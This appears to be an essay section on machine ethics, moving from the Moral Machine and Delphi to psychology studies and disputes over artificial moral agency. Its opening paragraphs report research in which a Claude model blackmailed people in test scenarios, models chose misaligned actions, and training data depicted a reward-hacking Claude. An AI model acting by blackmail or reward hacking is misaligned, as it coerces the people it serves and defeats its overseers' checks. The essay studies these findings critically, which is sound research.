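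In *Alignment Pretraining*, the rise in misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent did not appear on a held-out set of questions. After post-training in the main set-up, the effect reversed, and the model that had read more about bad AI chose the misaligned action less often. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run with different random starting points. Their models were also too weak to carry out long tasks, so the study shows which option a model picks in answer to a written question, not what it would do with access to someone's email.

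Descriptions of well-behaved AI had a clearer effect, which weakened but persisted after post-training in *Alignment Pretraining*. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a misaligned action and decided against it. Adding such documents worked better than removing discussion of misaligned AI, perhaps because a model trained without accounts of high-stakes choices has no examples to draw on when it has to make one. The models also did slightly worse on tests of general ability, losing an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

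Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned to expect bad behaviour from AI through science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the suspicion. But they did not train a model without science fiction for comparison. Their stories reduced blackmail, which shows that stories can influence a model but doesn't establish that earlier stories caused the problem.

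The suspicion was then misread, as the Moral Machine data had been. Euronews (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying "we believe" the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil. Silicon Canals (2026) published a correction on 3 October because an earlier article had presented science fiction as a proven cause. The corrected version adds that the research gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible.

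*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Hu and colleagues' experiments to argue that publishing descriptions of dangerous AI may make the dangers more likely. The amount of text in those experiments counts against this as advice to an individual. An article of 10,000 words is about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Hu and colleagues' documents about a reward-hacking Claude came to 149.9 million tokens, the equivalent of more than 11,000 such articles. A developer who chooses the training text can do far more than one philosopher, whose silence would make no measurable difference and would deprive human readers of the warning.

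### Warning signs and precautions

In the Moral Machine and Delphi, nobody presented the verdict as their own. Moral Machine players chose between crashes, researchers counted the choices, and engineers who used the counts could say they were only following the data. Crowdworkers judged everyday situations for Delphi, its makers said they were describing those judgements, and visitors to its website read verdicts on what was wrong. If nobody involved is prepared to defend the moral principle behind a verdict, a reader should suspect that a description has turned into a recommendation.

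Another warning sign is an answer given as a percentage of agreement when the original question was about what is right. So is a format that doesn't let anyone reject the question, like the two-way choice between crashes or the single answer from Delphi. Publicity should be checked separately, because "universal machine ethics" and "moral machine" implied more than surveys of opinion could provide. A missing "if" is also a warning sign, as in Nordmann's foreshortened conditional. "Whom should the car kill?" makes sense only if the car can recognise its victims, predict the crash and still have a choice.

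The makers of both systems said their aims were descriptive, but their work was still taken as a recommendation because subtitles, press releases and the systems' own answers suggested a normative aim. Stating the aim would have helped more if the researchers had also said what the results could not support, for example, "These data do not show which lives a car should spare."

Stated assumptions would have been more useful to the engineers. If a trolley paper begins "Suppose the car knows everyone's age and is certain who will die," they can see immediately that it isn't about any car they are building. Delphi's most important assumption was whose opinions it was predicting. Every answer should have stated this, since visitors read the answers and rarely the paper.

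Limits on use work only if something enforces them. Delphi's tick boxes warned users but did not change its answers. Its makers now ask researchers to fill out a form to get the dataset and to write to them for the model, so they can at least find out how someone plans to use either one. A rule like the German commission's would be stronger still if a legislature adopted it, because it would bind even manufacturers who have never read the thought experiment.

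None of these notices reliably protects a text from a language model. A model may learn the behaviour in a story despite a preface saying the story is not an example to follow. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* recommended that website owners try to block the programs that collect training text, but admitted that no method is foolproof. Anyone can also quote the text elsewhere.

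## When a moral verdict distorts the description

People also make the opposite mistake of letting their verdict on a machine shape their account of what it could be. A philosopher who dreads robot judges may decide too quickly that no machine could understand mercy. One who longs for robot carers may describe them as endlessly patient without asking whether anyone could build such a machine. Both may believe they described the machine first and judged it afterward.

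### Morality and judgements of possibility

In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) report three psychology studies suggesting that adults often treat immoral and irrational events as impossible by default.

Phillips (2017) explains the task for general readers in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various responses were possible. The 144 responses included ordinary ones (taking a taxi), physically impossible ones (levitating), immoral ones (hijacking a car) and irrational ones (selling the car in exchange for a lift). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect. Both groups said the ordinary actions were possible.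 The hurried group called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, whereas the group that reflected rarely did.

Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions alone. Hurried participants called as many as half of them impossible, and those with more time still called a quarter impossible. In both accounts reflection weakens the effect, but it is unclear how much remains. Reflection may also not change every judgement that depends on possibility. Phillips and Cushman found that people's judgements about whether someone was forced to act follow their quick sense of what was possible rather than their considered one.

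Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the experiment in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how immoral the action was. A wartime setting, where killing enemy soldiers is permissible, did not change what people called possible in the way the researchers had predicted.

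Children mix up the two questions more than adults do. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, told eight stories to 80 children aged 3 to 10 and 101 adult students. In one, a girl doesn't want to go to school. She might lie to her mother and say the school is closed, which is immoral, or snap her fingers and turn the day into Saturday, which is impossible. Participants said whether such things could happen in real life or whether they would be okay to do. Since young children might have taken "Could it happen?" to mean "Is it likely?", the researchers asked another 74 children and 78 adults whether the events would take magic and whether the person could be punished.

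| Share of events that participants judged possible | Children under 6 | Older children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral events: could happen in real life | 53% | 89% | 96% |
| Immoral events: would not take magic | 75% | 91% | 96% |
| Impossible events: could happen in real life | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Impossible events: would not take magic | 43% | 27% | 1% |

The youngest children said that 47 per cent of the immoral events were impossible in real life, but that only 25 per cent would take magic. The wording of the real-life question may therefore explain some of the 47 per cent, although different children answered the two questions. Shtulman and Phillips write that most of the younger children claimed it would take magic to do something immoral. Most may have said so about at least one event, but on average they said it about only a quarter of the immoral events.

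Beliefs about possibility can also affect moral judgements. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, researchers recruited 584 people to judge the morality of 240 actions and 192 people to judge whether the same actions were possible. In one story, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and discovers that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead, lie about the cake, or zap the nuts out of it. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call improbable, irrational and impossible actions impermissible, and their quick moral answers were closely related to other people's quick answers about possibility. So if someone calls something both impossible and wrong, we can't tell from this alone which belief came first.

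None of these experiments was about machines, and none tested philosophers. The participants judged lies, cakes and car trouble, often in less than two seconds, while a philosopher may spend a year on a paper about moral agency. "Could Melissa lie to her mother?" is also a much easier question than "Could a machine be a moral agent?", which depends partly on what "moral agent" means. The experiments give philosophers a reason to check their own work for this confusion, but no evidence that any particular philosopher has made this mistake.

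### Do the two kinds of view go together?

If verdicts shaped descriptions, we might expect people who oppose moral machines to think less of what machines can be. A small set of published opinions allows a rough comparison. In 2018, van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticised six reasons for making artificial moral agents: that they are inevitable, prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better about morality than people do, and help us understand human morality. Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied together in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Each gave their own position, except Susan and Michael Anderson, who gave a joint one.

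| Contributor | What moral machines are or could be | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Alejandro Rosas | AI with human-level intelligence will have the status of a person | Give it moral knowledge, but not the freedom to set morality aside out of self-interest |
| Susan and Michael Anderson | Machines can make ethical decisions and act on them, but can't be morally responsible | Develop them, keep people involved where the ethics is disputed, and blame the human makers |
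| Adam Poulsen | Sufficiently intelligent robots can be explicit ethical agents | Use them where it is sensible, such as in care, and only within set limits |
| Alan Winfield | Whether a computer can model moral behaviour is a scientific question | Study such machines, but be sceptical about using them in the real world |

People can separate their views about what moral machines could do from their views about how they should be used. Rosas expects the most of machines but still wants to restrict them. Winfield builds models of ethical behaviour to learn what moral agency involves, but doubts that anyone should rely on the results outside the laboratory. However, all eight contributors think the scientific study of moral machines has considerable value, and none wants the research to stop, so we can't tell from this group how often the two kinds of view go together among philosophers in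 general.

Even a strong correlation between what philosophers believe a machine could do and whether they approve of its use would not prove bias. Suppose 50 of 100 philosophers think a robot could understand a patient's reasons for refusing treatment, and 40 of those 50 want robots to handle refusals. Of the other 50, only 5 want this. Belief and verdict then match for 85 of the 100 philosophers, but all of them may be reasoning well, because a robot's inability to understand patients' reasons is a good reason not to let it handle refusals.

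A shared habit of thought could produce the same pattern. Shtulman and Phillips describe an earlier study, by Shtulman and Tong, in which college-educated adults judged whether extraordinary events, such as teleporting an object, were possible and whether unusual actions, such as replacing a borrowed necklace with an exact copy, were permissible. Adults who accepted more of the events tended to accept more of the actions, even after the researchers controlled for how easily each person felt disgust. To explain their answers, some participants looked for a principle that the case violated, while others looked for circumstances in which it could happen or would be acceptable. A philosopher who habitually looks for such circumstances will probably judge more machines possible and more of them permissible, without either belief causing the other.

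To show that a verdict has distorted a description, a critic needs to find where in the argument a conclusion about the machine depends on what the author wants.

### Definitions that produce the desired answer

A moral verdict can distort the definition of moral agency, because an author can often choose conditions that machines will fail. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that computers cannot be moral agents. According to *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), she requires an agent to have its own beliefs, desires and other mental states, which together give it a reason to act and directly cause what its body does. She also argues that computers will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they behave.

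No engineer could overcome that last objection, because improving a machine does not change where it came from. The objection could still be correct. A robot dog can never be a mammal either, and excluding it does not suggest prejudice. But anyone who proposes such a condition should be able to defend it without mentioning what would happen if machines met it.

Fear of losing human responsibility can easily influence arguments that machines are not agents. Behdadi and Munthe quote Grodzinsky and colleagues, who argue that a designer remains responsible for a machine even after it has changed itself so much that nobody can discern the designer's original intentions, because the designer's constraints still greatly influenced how it changed. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the machine is not an agent unless we also assume that the machine and its designer cannot both be responsible.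 When someone hires an assassin, both of them are responsible for the murder.

The Andersons have the same concern but keep it separate from their description. They say that machines lack the qualities that allow people to hold human beings morally responsible, and are therefore not full ethical agents. They then say this is good, because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want to blame the people who design and build them. A reader who would like machines to be responsible can reject the second claim and still accept the first. The argument would be much worse if it were "Machines cannot be responsible, because otherwise manufacturers would escape blame". The possibility that manufacturers might escape blame is a reason to write a better law, but it isn't evidence about whether machines can be responsible.

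Enthusiasts can fit the definition to their hopes in the same way. Behdadi and Munthe report that some authors want to widen the concept of moral agency so that people can take full advantage of machines that reason and act better than the typical human. But a hospital can benefit from a machine's decisions without calling it an agent. A wider definition would need support from clear cases of agency. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offer one that requires an agent to interact with its surroundings, change itself without immediate outside influence, and adjust how it changes in response to the results. A heating system that learns when a family is at home seems to meet all three conditions. If the definition makes that system a moral agent, it is too wide, even if it is convenient when applied to robot carers.

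Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, as Poulsen and colleagues report, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and advises a person on the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but a person makes the final decision. The distinction helps critics because it implies that a machine can be involved in life-and-death decisions without being a moral agent. The Andersons, who develop ethical machines, still respond to it with "Fair enough". They dispute what van Wynsberghe and Robbins infer from the example, but not the description itself.

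Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, thinks the vocabulary causes trouble because people describe machines in terms that normally apply to humans, and perhaps can't avoid doing so. He suggests examining how "agency" and "morality" change meaning when we apply them to machines. An author could then say that a robot has agency in one specified sense but not in another, so the author's preferences would have less influence on the answer.

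### Who has to prove what

A verdict can also affect a description by changing who has to prove their case. Someone who opposes a machine may treat it as impossible until its makers prove otherwise, while someone who wants it may treat it as possible until critics refute it. Both can then present the lack of proof as a fact about the machine.

Bostrom and Ord addressed this burden in 2006 with the reversal test, a well-known argument from the debate over human enhancement. The test is meant to reveal status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for the way things are. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, we ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best. Suppose that robots choose the dose for one patient in twenty, and a doctor objects to both a higher and a lower share. She may have a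 good reason, perhaps that robots do better with one rare disease and worse with everything else. If she can't offer a reason, we may suspect that she is just used to one in twenty.

Nordmann objected that the people promising a technology should supply the evidence. This is compatible with requiring the doctor to defend a preference, because the doctor is choosing among options that the hospital actually has, while Nordmann was asking whether the promised option existed at all. The reversal test also works poorly for a machine that nobody has built, such as a full ethical agent, because the number of such machines is already zero and can't be reduced.

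More importantly, the test can only challenge a verdict. If the doctor fails to defend her preference, that does not show that robots are good at choosing doses. Similarly, when prosecutors fail to prove a charge, the defendant goes free, but the failure is not evidence that somebody else committed the crime. A court needs a rule about the burden of proof because it has to decide by the end of the trial. Someone who is only describing a machine has no such deadline and can write "Nobody knows whether this is possible".

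Claims that moral machines are inevitable also shift the burden to critics, whose objections seem pointless unless they can show how to stop the machines from arriving. Poulsen rejects this argument in the 2019 replies, but he says that moral machines will inevitably become *necessary*, at least in healthcare, because the world has too few carers. Elsewhere he limits their use to situations where it is possible and sensible. The shortage is a reason to want such machines, but it is not evidence that engineers can build them.

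Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. It follows that nobody ought to build an impossible machine. But we cannot infer that a machine is impossible because nobody ought to build it; hijacking a car, for example, is wrong but possible. Nor can an enthusiast prove that we can build robot carers by arguing that we ought to. That inference is valid, but he cannot establish the duty without first showing that we can fulfil it.

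The Andersons make a more modest claim about inevitability. They argue that machine ethics will inevitably be needed because engineers are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. This claim relies on facts about existing machines, which readers can check. It leaves open whether the best response is a machine that makes ethical decisions, a simpler machine with tighter limits, or a human nurse instead of a machine.

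### The case for putting the moral question first

Behdadi and Munthe argue that moral concerns should lead the debate about artificial moral agents, provided this is done openly, although letting them lead has so far looked like a mistake. They recommend that philosophers stop discussing in theory which conditions an artificial system must meet to be a moral agent, and instead ask how far such systems should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

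Behdadi and Munthe reach this view after reviewing the long dispute over what moral agency requires. On the standard view, which Johnson defends, an agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. On the functionalist view, which Floridi and Sanders defend, it only needs to behave and react in certain ways. Behdadi and Munthe find that the participants use key concepts so confusingly that it is often unclear whether they disagree or are even answering the same question. They also consider it increasingly doubtful that consciousness matters as much as many participants assume. They argue that the dispute has little bearing on what anyone should do with a real machine, though people who use such machines urgently need guidance.

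Suppose a hospital robot gives a patient the wrong dose. The hospital has to decide who apologises, who pays, whether to let the robot continue, and whether nurses who trusted it deserve blame. A functionalist could agree with a defender of the standard view on all of these questions and disagree with another functionalist on every one. The hospital can't wait for philosophers to settle what agency is, just as legal systems allowed companies to own property and sign contracts without first deciding whether a company has a mind.

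The proposal also avoids the distortion described above. An author who writes "Hospitals should not treat robots as responsible for mistakes" has made a normative claim and can defend it as one, without presenting it as a discovery about the nature of machines. If her real concern is that manufacturers might escape blame, this is a more honest way to argue.

But to answer the practical question, we often have to return to the description. Behdadi and Munthe themselves report the argument that blame loses its meaning if its target feels no shame or remorse. If that is right, a hospital deciding whether to blame a robot needs to know whether the robot can feel anything, or at least whether blaming it changes how it behaves. Someone could reply that blame has other purposes, such as showing the patient's family that the hospital takes the mistake seriously. To judge that reply, we would still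 want to know what the robot is like.

Giving up the theoretical debate would also make some mistakes harder to notice. If a hospital treats a robot as a moral agent because this is convenient, and nobody asks whether it is one, nobody can discover that the hospital was wrong. The mistake could be serious because, as Behdadi and Munthe note, on some ethical theories only moral agents deserve moral consideration for their own sake. They don't assume such a theory, but if one were true, excluding machines from human practices for convenience could hide that people were wronging them.

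If philosophers debated only how machines should take part in human life, they would also have little reason to study unwelcome or useless machines. Nobody needs guidelines for Metzinger's anti-natalist superintelligence, but people can still learn from thinking about it.

The proposal is therefore more useful for making decisions that can't wait than for replacing the older debate. A hospital could adopt the rule that its managers answer for every dose a robot gives, and say that the rule implies nothing about whether the robot is a moral agent. If philosophers later show that it is one, the hospital will know to reconsider that rule.

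### Reversing the verdict

An author can check for distortion by asking whether she would change the description if she reversed her verdict but kept the same evidence. This can reveal distortion that a search for hidden verdicts in the wording could miss, because a neutrally worded sentence can still contain a condition the author chose to exclude machines. Bostrom and Ord's test instead reverses a proposed change in the world and keeps the author's opinions fixed.

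A critic of hospital robots might write, "A machine cannot be a moral agent if its designers chose its goals." She should ask whether she would still believe this if she were convinced that the robots would save thousands of lives. Since it is hard to imagine away one's own opinions, she can also apply the condition to a case where she would prefer the opposite answer, such as a woman whose parents used genetic engineering to give her a lifelong ambition to become a nurse. If the critic considers this woman a moral agent, then having goals that someone else chose does not rule out agency. The critic needs to find another difference between the woman and the robots, or drop the condition.

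An enthusiast can do the same. If he writes that a care robot understands its patients because it answers their questions so well, he should imagine a program that uses the same skill to sell those patients worthless insurance, and ask whether it understands them too. If he says it does, his standard is at least consistent. If he calls the program a mere manipulator of words, he has been crediting the care robot with understanding because of its good intentions.

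Authors may misjudge their own impartiality, so it helps to show the description to someone who holds the opposite verdict. The Andersons accept van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction, which is better evidence of its fairness than any assurance from its proponents would be. But opponents can agree and still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption about how the machines work.

A description that fails the check may still be true. Someone who hates robots can be right that they lack moral agency. But the author has to find support for the description that does not depend on her verdict. If the critic of hospital robots can't find any, she can still keep the point she cares about most by writing, "A machine whose designers chose its goals might be a moral agent. Even if it is, hospitals should not let it overrule their patients."
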